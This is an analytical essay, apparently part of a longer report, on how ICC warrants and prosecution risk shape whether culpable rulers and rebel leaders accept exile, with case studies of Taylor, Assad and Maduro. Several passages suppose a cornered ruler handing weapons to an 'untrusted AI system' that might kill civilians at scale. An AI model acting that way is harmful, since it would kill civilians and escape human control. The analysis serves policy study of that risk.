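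The two studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. The five-point scale covers abuses such as torture and political imprisonment, so a ruler can score badly without having killed 1,000 noncombatants. Later leaders might also score worse if human rights reporting became more thorough. The comparison also rests on a visual reading of a scatter plot with few exiles in the later years. It gives reason to doubt that the drop was as large as sixfold, but it is only weak evidence that there was no drop.

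### Rebel leaders leave more often but have fewer places to go

Prosecution appears to affect rebel leaders differently from presidents. A president is usually safest at home while in office, whereas a rebel leader already faces the government's army and courts there. Rebels often protect themselves by negotiating an amnesty, but international law now makes it harder for governments to offer one for serious crimes. Myung Jung Kim argues in *The Narrowing Path* that this pushes culpable rebel leaders abroad.

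Kim traced 434 rebel leaders, 93 of whom went into exile at least once after their war began. The main analysis covers 1989 to 2017 and counts a leader as culpable if Amnesty International had documented human rights violations by the group under that leader. This is a much looser standard than Krcmaric's, and 56% of the leaders met it. Where the home country's law required punishment for war crimes, a culpable leader was about one percentage point more likely to flee in a given year. Greater ICC involvement in the country raised that yearly chance by about 1.5 points. Over ten years, this would mean roughly 14 more leaders in every 100 going into exile. Kim found no similar effect for leaders who were not culpable by this standard.

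Once abroad, these leaders can face trial at the ICC or in another country's courts. ICC member states must help the court make arrests, as Belgium did in 2008 when it detained the Congolese rebel leader Jean-Pierre Bemba and sent him to The Hague. Some countries also claim universal jurisdiction, the power to try certain grave crimes wherever they took place and whatever the suspect's nationality. According to Kim, more than twenty rebel commanders have faced trial on that basis in the past two decades. Even a sponsor may not protect them. Rwanda had backed the Congolese rebel Laurent Nkunda but detained him under international pressure after he fled there in 2009.

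Kim compared the places where exiled rebels settled with all the places they could have chosen. Since 1998, culpable leaders have tended to avoid countries whose laws provide for universal jurisdiction, while leaders with clean records have not. Culpable leaders also avoided ICC members, but this result was statistically significant only for those whose groups had killed more than 50 civilians in a year. Some of the estimates are implausibly large, implying odds that differ by a factor of several million, which usually means that a category contains almost no cases. These estimates are consistent with culpable rebels avoiding such countries, but they don't reliably measure how strongly the rebels avoid them.

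Closing foreign havens can also lead rebels to resume negotiations. Kim (2026), in *Crumbling Safe Havens?*, finds that rebel groups operating abroad are more likely to obtain an amnesty at home when they face legal risk in the host country. Together, Kim's studies suggest that legal pressure moves rebel leaders towards whichever side of the border looks safer. If both sides look dangerous, a rebel leader is in much the same position as Krcmaric's culpable ruler. Neither study tests whether such a leader would turn to untrusted AI.

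### The havens that remain

Exile has become harder for culpable rulers to find, but some still find it. Krcmaric's book lists Bashar al-Assad of Syria among the rulers clinging to power because they had no safe exit, yet Russia has since taken him in. Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026) adds that Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine is still in Russia and that Askar Akayev of Kyrgyzstan lived there for 16 years. Those two cases fit Krcmaric's theory because neither ruler presided over enough killing to meet his threshold for culpability. Assad's case counts against the strongest form of the theory.

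The safest hosts are now likely to be governments that can ignore both the courts and Western pressure. When Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia gave up power in 2017, he went to Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship that is not an ICC member. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch argue that he chose it because democracies and ICC members would have been riskier. A ruler on bad terms with every such government may have no credible host.

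A small drop in exile's reliability could matter more once AI is available. In the earlier example, exile had to be more than 25% reliable to beat fighting on without AI, but more than 87.5% reliable to beat the AI gamble. If fear of extradition lowers the ruler's estimate of exile's reliability from 90% to 80%, exile is still far better than fighting on without AI, but now worse than the gamble.

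Krcmaric's results suggest that many culpable rulers trust exile much less than that, because they stayed and fought even when AI was not an option. With the example's values, their estimates must already be below the lower threshold. To make exile more attractive than the AI gamble, a host would have to raise those estimates above the higher one.

Rulers who have not committed atrocities, by contrast, can still go into exile. If they gave an untrusted AI system control of weapons and it killed civilians on a large scale, they could become culpable, and hosts could refuse to protect them. For these rulers, the threat of prosecution may be a reason to refuse the AI plan.

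## Do International Criminal Court warrants prolong wars?

Krcmaric's comparison of the years before and after 1998 concerns a general fear of prosecution, whereas an ICC arrest warrant names one person whom every member state then has a duty to arrest. The court can also issue one during a war. The Allies tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg only after defeating them, but international courts have pursued suspects during wars since the 1990s, as Kersten (2014) points out in *Justice in Conflict*. According to Kersten, the German scholar Otto Kirchheimer asked as early as 1961 whether the prospect of a trial might lead the leaders of a future war to fight to the bitter end.

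### How a warrant could keep a leader fighting

A warrant makes peace talks more dangerous. Talks often take place abroad or with foreign mediators, who might arrest a wanted leader, so the leader has reason to stay in a stronghold. The political scientist Alyssa Prorok adds in *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* (Just Security, December 2025) that negotiating was risky even before the court existed. Gunmen killed the Iranian Kurdish leader Abdul Rahman Ghassemlou in 1989 during talks with Iranian representatives, and in 2001 a Burundian rebel group sacked its leader for talking to the government.

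Governments often offer rebels amnesty in return for peace. A warrant also makes that offer less valuable, because the amnesty may not prevent a trial in The Hague. The court's founding treaty does not explicitly forbid the court to honour amnesties, but in practice its prosecutors have refused to recognise them. Leaders cannot bargain with the court directly either. *Threats and Commitments* (Bates, 2025) notes that the prosecutor has never indicated any willingness to negotiate the removal of a warrant. Only the UN Security Council can suspend a case (see *How an exit guarantee can be made to last*).

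Both arguments assume that leaders take the court seriously. The political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons, quoted in Kim's *The Double Bind of International Justice* (2026), find it odd to call the court too weak to deter atrocities but frightening enough to prolong wars. One answer, in line with Krcmaric's theory, is that leaders have little to fear from the court until they lose power. A president who expects to stay in power may therefore ignore the court when ordering an atrocity and fear it only once the war starts going badly.

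### Punishment at home and punishment in The Hague

Prorok (2017), in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, tested these arguments on civil conflicts in 48 countries between 2002 and 2013, counting each pairing of a government and a rebel group separately. Prorok found no evidence that ICC involvement, which includes examinations and investigations as well as warrants, helped to end conflicts. ICC involvement significantly lowered a conflict's chance of ending only where leaders faced a relatively low risk of punishment at home.

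In the 2025 article, Prorok explains this by comparing the punishments. The ICC has no death penalty, its sentences are relatively short and its defendants get a fair trial, whereas a defeated leader may face torture or execution at home. A leader who already expects that treatment has little more to fear from the ICC, but one who could have lived safely at home under an amnesty has much to lose from a warrant.

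A warrant can still affect a ruler whom the rebels would execute anyway. As Krcmaric argues, the risk of extradition makes exile less reliable, and exile may be the ruler's only way to survive besides staying in power.

| What the leader expects after losing | What a warrant changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A safe life at home under an amnesty | The amnesty no longer prevents a trial abroad | More reason to fight on |
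| Death at home, but with an offer of exile | The host may hand the leader over | More reason to fight on |
| Death at home, with no offer of exile | Prison in The Hague becomes an alternative to death | Little change, or a reason to surrender |

Prorok's result depends on indirect measures because researchers cannot observe what punishment a leader expects. The court also tends to enter conflicts that are already hard to settle, which could make its involvement look more harmful than it is. Prorok's finding held after adjustments for this, but such adjustments are less dependable with few countries, and the court had opened formal investigations in only eight by the end of 2013.

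ICC involvement does not rule out a peace deal. Bates counts 832 agreements relating to civil conflicts since the court's creation, nearly 30% of them in countries where the court was involved. The court's involvement made agreements more likely to promise domestic trials. The ICC can take a case only if the country concerned is unwilling or unable to prosecute genuinely, so a national trial can keep a leader from being tried in The Hague.

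Colombia used this rule. ICC prosecutors had been openly examining its conflict since 2006, and in 2012 they warned the government against shielding anyone from criminal responsibility. The government and the FARC rebels later agreed to set up a national tribunal that would give very lenient sentences to defendants who acknowledged their crimes. Just Security's *Pursuing Truth, Not Peace* reports that the ICC accepted the arrangement and did not open an investigation. A leader who expects to survive at home might find such a trial bearable, but it would not help a ruler whom the victors intend to kill.

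Kim finds that the effect of legal pressure on rebels also depends on whether they have somewhere safe to go. More than half of rebel groups are present in a foreign country. In data from 1946 to 2023, civil wars tended to end sooner when rebels risked prosecution in the country sheltering them but could still negotiate a safe return home. Wars lasted longer when rebels risked prosecution in both places. More civilians were killed in the shorter wars, which Kim attributes to rebels seeking a stronger bargaining position before they settled.

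### Dictators who might have stepped down

Some rulers give up power through a deal with the opposition, without fleeing or losing a war. Nalepa and Powell (2016) asked in *The Role of Domestic Opposition and International Justice Regimes* when a dictator can believe an opposition's promise of amnesty. The promise is more credible if the opposition has also killed civilians, because prosecuting past crimes could put its own members on trial. A strong ICC undermines this arrangement because it could prosecute both sides whatever they had agreed.

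Nalepa and Powell tested the idea on data from 1998 to 2007, measuring the court's strength by whether a country and its neighbours had joined it. Chicago Policy Review's *Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* reports that where the court was weak, a culpable dictator's estimated probability of stepping down rose from about 50% to over 90% as the number of civilians the opposition had killed rose from 0 to 12,623. Where the court was strong, the estimated probability stayed slightly above zero, however many civilians the opposition had killed.

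These estimates are too extreme to take literally. The court opened in 2002 and announced its first warrants in 2005, so for most of the period a "strong" ICC meant little more than a widely ratified treaty. Countries that joined also differed in other ways from those that stayed out. And the pattern largely held regardless of how culpable the dictator was. If fear of trial were the whole explanation, the pattern should have been clearly weaker among less culpable dictators.

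The reasoning about promises is more useful than the numbers. In the hypothetical civil war, the ruler would have more reason to trust an amnesty from rebels who had also committed atrocities, if the ICC was unlikely to intervene.

Trials in neighbouring countries may also affect a dictator's willingness to leave. *Human rights prosecutions and autocratic survival* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2015) found that personalist dictatorships, in which power belongs to one ruler rather than to a party or an army, are less likely to become democracies when their neighbours prosecute human rights abusers. It found no such effect in other dictatorships. After a transition, a ruling party can contest elections and an army keeps its weapons, which gives their leaders some protection, but a personalist ruler usually has no such institution to rely on.

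These trials took place in the neighbours' own courts, so they are not direct evidence about ICC warrants, but they do suggest which rulers would be hardest to reassure with an exit guarantee. By inference, personalist rulers may also be the most likely to gamble on untrusted AI, since few colleagues could overrule them.

### Surrender as a way out

A warrant may also give a cornered leader a way to survive. *Is Enforcement Necessary for Effectiveness?* (Gilligan 2006) presents a formal model in which a foreign state decides whether to offer a brutal leader asylum. A leader who is very likely to be overthrown would rather surrender to an international court than try to stay in office, so the foreign state has no reason to offer anything better. A more secure leader would never surrender, but the foreign state can still offer asylum to persuade them to leave. In the model, the court therefore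 punishes some leaders who were about to fall and prolongs nobody's rule, but this result relies on the disputed assumption that hosts can shelter leaders without penalty.

Two militia commanders behaved much as the model predicts. Bosco Ntaganda, a leader of the M23 rebels in the Democratic Republic of Congo, walked into the US embassy in Rwanda in 2013 and asked to go to The Hague. Analysts think infighting within M23 had put his life in danger. Ali Kushayb, a militia leader in Darfur, surrendered in 2020 after his protector, President Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, lost power. Prorok cites both as anecdotal evidence that a warrant can offer an embattled leader a relatively safe way out. Both men still received long prison sentences, 30 years for Ntaganda and 20 for Kushayb.

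The court had sought Ntaganda since 2006 and Kushayb since 2007, but they surrendered only when they lost their protection at home. M23 kept fighting for several months after Ntaganda's surrender. Neither man was a head of state, and no head of state is known to have surrendered to the ICC to escape enemies at home.

Surrender of this kind would probably come too late to stop a ruler from recklessly enlisting AI. Ntaganda and Kushayb surrendered when they had little power left, but a ruler could hand weapons to an AI system weeks earlier, while still in command of them.

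The AI gamble may also be more attractive than prison. In the earlier numerical example, suppose that a cell in The Hague is worth 15 to the ruler. Surrender is then better than fighting on without AI, which is worth 10, but worse than enlisting either the weakened AI system, worth 20, or the system on offer, worth 35. Even if Gilligan is right about cornered leaders in past wars, such leaders might refuse to surrender once they had an AI system to try.

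### Kony at Juba

Joseph Kony led the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group from northern Uganda. Uganda's government asked the ICC to investigate the conflict, and in October 2005 the court announced warrants for Kony and four other LRA commanders. In May 2006, President Yoweri Museveni offered the group's leaders amnesty in exchange for peace. According to Prorok, an ICC spokesperson ridiculed the offer and said Uganda was "under obligation" to help arrest them.

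Talks began in July 2006 in Juba, in what is now South Sudan. Kony stayed away and sent delegates who did not face warrants. The LRA repeatedly demanded that the ICC drop its case and proposed a traditional justice process that would have spared its leaders prison. When the final agreement was ready in April 2008, Kony did not come to sign it. Prorok attributes his absence to fear of arrest.

Kony's case fits both arguments about talks and amnesties, but the warrants were probably not the only obstacle. They came before the talks and did not prevent almost two years of negotiation. Kony had fought Museveni's government for two decades and had little reason to trust its promises. In late 2007 he ordered the killing of his deputy, Vincent Otti, a leading supporter of the talks. Kersten also asks whether either side at Juba really wanted peace. If Kony never intended to settle, lifting the warrants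 would have changed little.

### Gaddafi in 2011

Muammar Gaddafi was already refusing to leave Libya when the ICC became involved. On 22 February 2011, a week into the uprising, he vowed on television to die there as a martyr. The Security Council referred Libya to the court four days later, Western air strikes began in March, and the judges issued a warrant for Gaddafi on 27 June.

The offers Gaddafi received were vague or unacceptable to the other side. In April the African Union proposed a ceasefire and talks. Gaddafi accepted, but the rebels refused because the plan did not require him to step down. In July, French and British ministers suggested that he might stay in Libya if he gave up power. With a warrant outstanding, nobody could promise that he would be safe from trial, and the rebels who would control the country might well have wanted him dead.

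Gaddafi's vow to die a martyr does not prove he would have refused to leave. Kersten writes that by the summer a looming military stalemate was prompting both sides to consider a political settlement. The warrant arrived at about that point and may have removed a small remaining chance of a deal. But Kersten's account of the failed negotiations also examines the opposition, the African Union and the intervening forces. The rebels had less need to compromise because NATO aircraft were supporting them.

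Kersten conducted about 80 interviews in Libya, in Uganda and at the court, and concluded that the effects of its interventions were "ultimately mixed". The effects depended on which side the court pursued, which reflected both its own interests and those of the states that had referred the conflict. In Uganda, where the government made the referral, the court has charged only rebels. A losing ruler who sees a warrant as a weapon of enemy governments may find it hard to believe those governments when they promise a safe exit.

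### The court in late 2026

Rulers now have to guess how much of the court will survive. On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC as an institution, having already penalised more than a dozen of its judges and prosecutors (CBS News, *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026). The measures block any assets the court has under US jurisdiction and give American companies and individuals six months to end their business with it (Lee, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States would "end the ICC" unless the court stopped threatening Americans.

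The sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027 and could cripple the court's work (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). The court still has 125 member states, but some have been leaving, and AFP's *ICC* (2026) calls this the toughest period in the court's history. The members moved their annual meeting from UN headquarters in New York to The Hague, partly because court officials are under US sanctions (Jimenez Martinez, 2026, *Governing Under Siege*).

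The court is still trying people. In September it convicted a former rebel commander from the Central African Republic of crimes against humanity (AFP, *ICC convicts C.Africa rebel leader*, 2026). On 30 November it opened the trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, over murders in his crackdown on drugs. He pleaded not guilty (AFP, *Duterte rejects crimes against humanity charges at landmark ICC trial*, 2026). Duterte had left office normally in 2022 and was living at home when his successor's government arrested him in 2025 and sent him to The Hague. Other leaders may conclude that retiring at home is safe only while the government remains friendly.

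Many suspects avoid arrest. An unofficial *International Criminal Court case tracker*, updated in November 2026, has 77 entries for known defendants. The court has convicted 15, and 27 no longer face charges, for reasons including death and acquittal. Two are in custody or have received a summons, and 33 are at large, although some may be dead or in a national prison.

A weaker court should make exile somewhat safer, because hosts will face less pressure to hand over their guests. It could also make amnesties more credible, if Nalepa and Powell are right. But exile may last for decades, a later US government could drop the sanctions, and national courts can still prosecute former leaders. Exile might therefore still fall short of the 87.5% reliability it needs in the earlier example to beat the AI system on offer. A court without money or staff also could not offer a cornered leader the survivable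 surrender that Gilligan described.

A reform intended to satisfy the United States could give some rulers a new reason to stay in office. Several diplomats told van den Berg privately that member countries could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state and government from non-member countries. If the reform protected those leaders only while they were in office, stepping down would expose them to trial.

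## Taylor, Assad and Maduro: three exile offers compared

Charles Taylor of Liberia went into exile in Nigeria in 2003, and less than three years later Nigeria gave him up for trial. Bashar al-Assad of Syria fled to Russia in December 2024 and still lives there. Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela reportedly turned down several offers of exile before American forces seized him in January 2026. None of the three had an AI system to rely on, so any conclusions about AI drawn from their cases are inferences.

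### Charles Taylor and Nigeria

Taylor became president in 1997 after leading the largest rebel force in Liberia's civil war. By mid-2003 two newer rebel groups held most of the country, and one was attacking the capital, Monrovia. Taylor knew what could happen to a defeated Liberian president. In 1990 rebels had captured one of his predecessors, Samuel Doe, and filmed themselves torturing him before he died.

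Taylor also faced trial abroad. In March 2003 the Special Court for Sierra Leone, set up by the UN and Sierra Leone's government to try crimes from that country's civil war, secretly indicted him for supporting rebels there. On 4 June, while Taylor was in Ghana for peace talks, the court's prosecutor made the indictment public and asked Ghana to arrest him, but Ghana let him fly home. Taylor had said at the talks that day that he would step aside if this would bring peace. Later that month he said he would serve out his term, and the Liberian rebels attacked Monrovia again. The fighting that summer killed hundreds of civilians, perhaps more than a thousand.

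Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, flew to Monrovia on 6 July and offered Taylor asylum. Taylor accepted but did not set a date for leaving. He wanted the charges dropped, and in August his government asked the International Court of Justice to cancel the arrest warrant. The case did not proceed because Sierra Leone did not accept that court's jurisdiction. President George W. Bush was publicly telling Taylor to leave, and Nigerian peacekeepers had begun to land. Taylor told Liberians, "God willing, I will be back," and on 11 August he handed power to his vice-president and flew to Nigeria with the indictment still in force.

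### What Nigeria had promised

Nigeria never published the full text of its terms. It gave Taylor a villa in the southern city of Calabar and told him to stay out of Liberian politics. Obasanjo refused to send him to the Special Court, but from late 2003 he also said he would consider a request from an elected Liberian government. It is unclear whether Taylor knew of that condition before he left. Nigeria arguably kept its word if he did, but broke it if he understood the offer as lasting asylum.

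Obasanjo came under pressure almost at once. In November 2003 the US Congress approved a $2 million reward for Taylor's capture. In 2005 the House of Representatives and the European Parliament called on Nigeria to hand him over, but Obasanjo refused. In November 2005 the UN Security Council authorised its peacekeepers in Liberia to arrest Taylor if he returned and to send him to the Special Court for trial.

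Ellen Johnson Sirleaf won Liberia's election that month and took office in January 2006. At first she said Taylor was not a priority, but her government depended on American aid and UN troops, and the United States wanted him tried. In March she asked Obasanjo to hand him over. On 25 March Nigeria announced that Liberia was free to take Taylor into custody, but did not arrest him. Two nights later he disappeared from his villa.

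Border guards caught Taylor on 29 March as he tried to cross into Cameroon. Obasanjo was in Washington to see Bush that day. While Taylor was missing, the White House had declined to confirm that the meeting would go ahead. Nigeria flew Taylor to Monrovia, where peacekeepers put him on a helicopter to Sierra Leone. The court moved his trial to The Hague for security reasons and in 2012 sentenced him to 50 years in prison for aiding and planning atrocities in Sierra Leone. He is serving the sentence in Britain.

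Taylor may have broken the terms of his exile. Within weeks of his arrival, Nigeria publicly warned him about contacts with Liberia, and the Special Court's prosecutor later accused him of involvement in a plot to kill the president of Guinea. Nigeria asked for proof and never announced that it had found a breach. When it released him to Liberia, it cited only Sirleaf's request. Other rulers could conclude that good behaviour would not have saved him. The next section, *How an exit guarantee can be made to last*, covers measures that might have protected him.

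### What Taylor's exile did for Liberia

The rebels lifted their siege of Monrovia within days of Taylor's departure, and a week after he left, the warring parties signed a peace agreement. The UN sent a force of about 15,000 troops. More than 100,000 people went through its disarmament programme, and Liberia has not returned to civil war.

Taylor might have fallen within weeks anyway, so his exile probably had little effect on who won. It mattered more for how the war ended, because it spared a crowded city a last battle and removed the main obstacle to a transitional government. By the time Nigeria gave Taylor up, his former fighters had disarmed and an elected government was in place, and the peacekeepers deserve much of the credit for both. These changes made his arrest far less dangerous for Liberia than it would have been in 2003.

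Liberia thus got a peaceful handover first and a trial later. This was close to the best available outcome for Liberians, but it depended on Taylor not foreseeing the trial, and every later ruler has been able to learn from his case.

Even so, Taylor may not have chosen badly. If the alternative was being killed, as Doe was, he got 31 months of comfortable exile and then imprisonment in a country without the death penalty.

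### Bashar al-Assad and the search for rescue

Most of the evidence about Assad's last days in power comes from unnamed aides, diplomats and officials. Some were accomplices who felt he had abandoned them, so they had a reason to make him look worse. *Assad's final hours in Syria*, a long reconstruction by the Reuters journalists Nakhoul, Gebeily and colleagues (2024), agrees on the main events with *Deception and betrayal*, a long New York Times account published by Deccan Herald.

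Assad had survived 13 years of civil war with help from Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed fighters. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) began an offensive in the north, and within three days they took Aleppo, Syria's second-largest city. Assad's soldiers earned less than $30 a month. Syrian military intelligence reports, which the New York Times reviewed, described rebel drone attacks across the country that the army had no way to counter.

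Assad first looked for military help. He was in Moscow on 28 November, but the Kremlin would not intervene, according to three regional diplomats. Its spokesman later said that Russia's priority was the war in Ukraine. Iran could do little to help, because Israel had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and was threatening Iranian aircraft bound for Syria. Assad then sent his foreign minister to ask Iraq for troops, but Iraq's leaders refused.

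Other governments were looking for a way to remove Assad peacefully. Deccan Herald reports that diplomats from half a dozen countries were involved, and that one proposal was for Assad to hand power to his military chief. An adviser to Iran's supreme leader told Assad to buy time by promising reforms and a government that included the opposition, and raised the possibility of refuge in Tehran or Moscow.

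Three members of Assad's inner circle told Nakhoul and colleagues that his first choice of refuge was the United Arab Emirates. They said the Emiratis turned him away because they feared an international backlash for sheltering a man under American and European sanctions over chemical weapons. Russia then agreed to take him. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, reportedly asked Turkey and Qatar to use their connections with HTS so that the rebels would let Assad leave. Both countries officially denied having such contacts. If the reports are right, Assad had a promise of safe passage from his enemies and a promise of asylum from Russia.

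### What Assad told his army

Hours before leaving, Assad told about 30 army and security chiefs that Russian help was on its way and urged them to hold out, according to a commander who was in the room. Palace staff prepared for a televised speech announcing a plan to share power. One of them came to believe that the speech was a ruse to keep them busy while Assad slipped away. Mohammed Jalali, then prime minister, is the only named witness to a late conversation with Assad. He said that he phoned at 10.30 that night to describe the panic in the streets, and that Assad answered, "Tomorrow, we will see."

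The two accounts differ on when Assad left Damascus. Nakhoul and colleagues report that he fled in the early hours of 8 December, but Deccan Herald reports that he left after dusk on the 7th, which would mean he took Jalali's call somewhere else. In both accounts, he flew to a Russian air base on the Syrian coast and from there to Moscow, where his wife and children were waiting.

Assad's relatives in Syria had to escape on their own. His brother Maher, who commanded one of the army's best divisions, was defending the capital with his soldiers when he learned by chance that Assad had fled, a former aide told AFP (Al-Monitor, 2024). The aide said Maher escaped by helicopter, but Iraqi officials described a journey across the desert. Two of Assad's cousins tried to drive to Lebanon. Rebels reportedly ambushed them and killed one, but Reuters could not confirm the death.

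Secrecy made Assad's escape safer, since officers who knew he was leaving might have stopped him or changed sides. But it left the people still holding the regime's weapons with no exit of their own and no time to arrange one. Members of Assad's Alawite minority were also left exposed (see *When the leader's own safety is not what is at stake*).

### Russia's protection of Assad since 2024

French judges have pursued Assad most persistently. They issued their first warrant in 2023, while he was still president, over chemical attacks in 2013. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he had immunity when it was issued. CFJC Today's *France’s highest court upholds some of Bashar Assad’s legal protections* (2025) reports that the court also said new warrants were possible now that he had left office. Magistrates issued a replacement four days later. By October they had three warrants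 out for him, according to *Assad targeted by new French arrest warrant* (2025).

Syria's new government also wants Assad. Before President Ahmed al-Sharaa visited Moscow in October 2025, a Syrian official told AFP that al-Sharaa would ask Vladimir Putin to hand Assad over. Neither president mentioned the matter in public afterwards.

On 11 August 2026 a Damascus court sentenced Assad to death in his absence for premeditated murder, torture, arbitrary detention and crimes against humanity. MercoPress' *Syrian court sentences Bashar al-Assad to death in absentia* (2026) reports that eight others received the same sentence, including Maher, who also has asylum in Russia. The only defendant in the courtroom was Atef Najib, Assad's cousin and a former security chief. He had stayed in Syria, where the new authorities captured him in January 2025.

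On 14 October 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Georgy Borisenko, called Assad's asylum "unshakable" and said that Damascus understood this. Noude (2026) points out in *La Russie ne va pas livrer Bachar al-Assad à la Syrie* that an extradition treaty Russia and Syria signed in 2022, when Assad was still in power, lets either side refuse if the suspect could face execution. The Syrian court therefore gave Russia a legal reason to keep Assad when it sentenced him to death.

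Borisenko would not say whether Syria had formally asked Russia to hand over Assad, according to Pressorg24's *Россия отказалась выдавать Сирии Башара Асада, которого приговорили к смертной казни*. In the same interview he discussed Russia's military bases in Syria, which the two governments plan to turn into joint training and logistics centres. Russia hopes to sign the agreements by the end of 2026. Syria's new government can still refuse, which gives it leverage, but so far Russia has negotiated over the bases without handing Assad over.

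### Nicolás Maduro and the offers he refused

Unlike Taylor and Assad, Maduro faced no rebel army threatening his capital, and his generals had stayed loyal. The danger came from the United States, which had charged him with drug trafficking in 2020 and in August 2025 doubled its reward for information leading to his arrest to $50 million. It then assembled a naval force in the Caribbean and began sinking boats that it said were carrying drugs.

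American and Vatican officials have confirmed only the outline of the exile offers. President Trump acknowledged speaking to Maduro by phone in November. After the capture, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Maduro had received several very generous offers, and Vice-President JD Vance wrote that Trump had offered "multiple off ramps". Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, confirmed that the Holy See had sought an agreement to avoid bloodshed, according to Página 12's *El Vaticano confirmó que intentó un acuerdo con Maduro para su exilio* (2026).

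The details come from anonymous sources and leaked documents. People briefed on the November call told reporters that Trump had offered Maduro and his family safe passage if they left at once. Maduro reportedly asked for more, including a full amnesty and an end to the ICC's investigation of Venezuela. He rejected a late-December US offer of exile in Turkey, according to a New York Times report that Latin Times (2026) summarises.

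Russia also made an offer. Documents obtained by the Washington Post describe a Christmas Eve meeting at which Parolin asked the American ambassador to the Holy See about Washington's plans and told him that Russia was ready to grant Maduro asylum. According to Ynetnews' *Proposed escape route for Maduro with money and asylum*, a person familiar with the offer said that Maduro could have kept his money and that Putin would have guaranteed his safety. The Spanish newspaper ABC's own diplomatic sources also described a Russian proposal sent through the Vatican, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia offered Maduro asylum via Vatican before US capture, sources say* (2026). The Holy See complained that the published account did not accurately reflect the conversation with the ambassador, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Detail Failed Exile Push for Maduro Before U.S. Raid*, but Parolin's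 own statement leaves little doubt that the Vatican was looking for an exit.

### Why Maduro stayed

Some reports suggest that Maduro thought Washington was bluffing. NDTV's *Nicolas Maduro Rejected Asylum Offers While US Planned His Capture* says he believed the November call had gone well, although he had been warned that the United States expected him to go. Nasha Niva, a Belarusian outlet summarising the same Washington Post report, adds that he did not grasp the danger he was in. He danced in public to a remix of one of his own speeches, and the New York Times reported that these appearances helped persuade some of Trump's advisers to go ahead with the raid.

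Maduro also reportedly doubted that protection abroad would last, and he had reason to. The American charges would still have stood while he was in exile, and a later president might not have honoured Trump's promise. To address this worry, mediators discussed countries that would guarantee not to extradite him to the United States.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence for both is weak. Maduro has not given his own account of the offers. American officials had a reason to say he had wasted his chances, because that made the raid look like a last resort.

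American forces captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Two days later he pleaded not guilty in New York to drug and weapons charges, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Maduro's Capture and Venezuela's Uncertain Future* (2026). His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president, and much of his government survived his removal. The section *Amnesty for officials and soldiers who abandon a leader* covers Venezuela's amnesty laws.

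In April the United States eased its sanctions to let Venezuela pay for the couple's defence (Deccan Chronicle, *Maduro Returns to US Court Amid Mounting Legal Pressure*, 2026). A judge has set the trial for 1 June 2027 (WPLG, *June 1 trial date set for Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro*, 2026). In September Maduro asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that he is immune as a head of state (ABC News, *Maduro seeks to have charges dismissed under immunity claims*, 2026). A search in early December found no ruling. American courts rejected a similar claim from Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler whom US forces seized in 1990, partly because Washington had never recognised him as head of state, and it had not recognised Maduro since 2019.

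### Hosts, odds and timing

| | Taylor | Assad | Maduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military position | Rebels attacking the capital | Army collapsing and rebels close to the capital | Army loyal, US forces offshore |
| Host | Nigeria | Russia | Russia or Turkey, reportedly |
| What the leader seems to have believed | That Nigeria would protect him despite the indictment | That he would fall without foreign troops | That the United States was bluffing |
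| When he decided to go | About five weeks after Nigeria's offer | Within hours of the capital's fall | Never |
| Result by December 2026 | Safe for 31 months, now serving 50 years | Safe for two years | Awaiting trial |

Nigeria was far more exposed to pressure than Russia is. It valued its relations with Washington, and in March 2006 it was completing a deal under which Western creditors cancelled about $18 billion of its debt. It had no treaty obligation to the Special Court, so the effective pressure was political. Russia is already under heavy Western sanctions and can veto Security Council resolutions. Putin has been under an ICC arrest warrant since 2023, so he has little reason to help set a precedent for trying former rulers abroad.

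But the two hosts may differ less than they seem to. Assad has been in Moscow for two years. Two years into Taylor's exile, he was still living in Calabar, and Obasanjo was insisting that nobody would pressure him into handing Taylor over. Assad's exile will not outlast Taylor's until July 2027. It also depends heavily on Putin, who is in his seventies, and a successor might value Syrian bases or better relations with Europe more than Putin's promise.

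The earlier numerical example helps to explain why Maduro refused while the other two accepted. Safe exile was worth 40 to the ruler in that example, and keeping power was worth 100. Suppose that Assad, on his last evening, thought he had a 2% chance of keeping power. Staying was then worth 2, and exile was better as long as it had more than a 5% chance of lasting. He could have fled even if he deeply distrusted Russia, so his flight is weak evidence of how reliable he thought its promise was.

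If Maduro thought there was a 70% chance that the United States was bluffing, staying was worth 70 to him. Exile was worth only 40 even with a perfect guarantee, so a stronger promise from Putin would have made no difference. By then Russia had sheltered Assad for a year, the best available evidence that it could protect a fallen ally. If Maduro was as confident as the reports suggest, it was more important for mediators to convince him that the threat was real than to improve the offer.

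That makes his refusal weaker evidence against the proposal. A ruler who thinks he is safe has little reason to hand power to an untrusted AI system. The danger would come if he realized his mistake after the offer of exile had lapsed, with such a system within reach. The raid left Maduro no time to accept exile or turn to an AI system.

Three well-known cases cannot show how often offers of exile work. They leave out rulers who never received an offer and those who left so quietly that few people noticed. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. Taylor, for example, had an unreliable host, but a court was also seeking him, and the government that succeeded his depended on the country most eager to see him tried. Nobody can say whether Taylor would still be free if he had gone to Libya, or whether Maduro would have left if the ships had arrived a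 year earlier.

### Does Assad's flight refute the theory?

Krcmaric found that culpable leaders go into exile much less often than other leaders. Assad was about as culpable as a leader can be, and he fled, but a single departure is compatible with that finding. It disproves only the strongest version of Krcmaric's theory about prosecution and exile, in which such leaders never go abroad any more.

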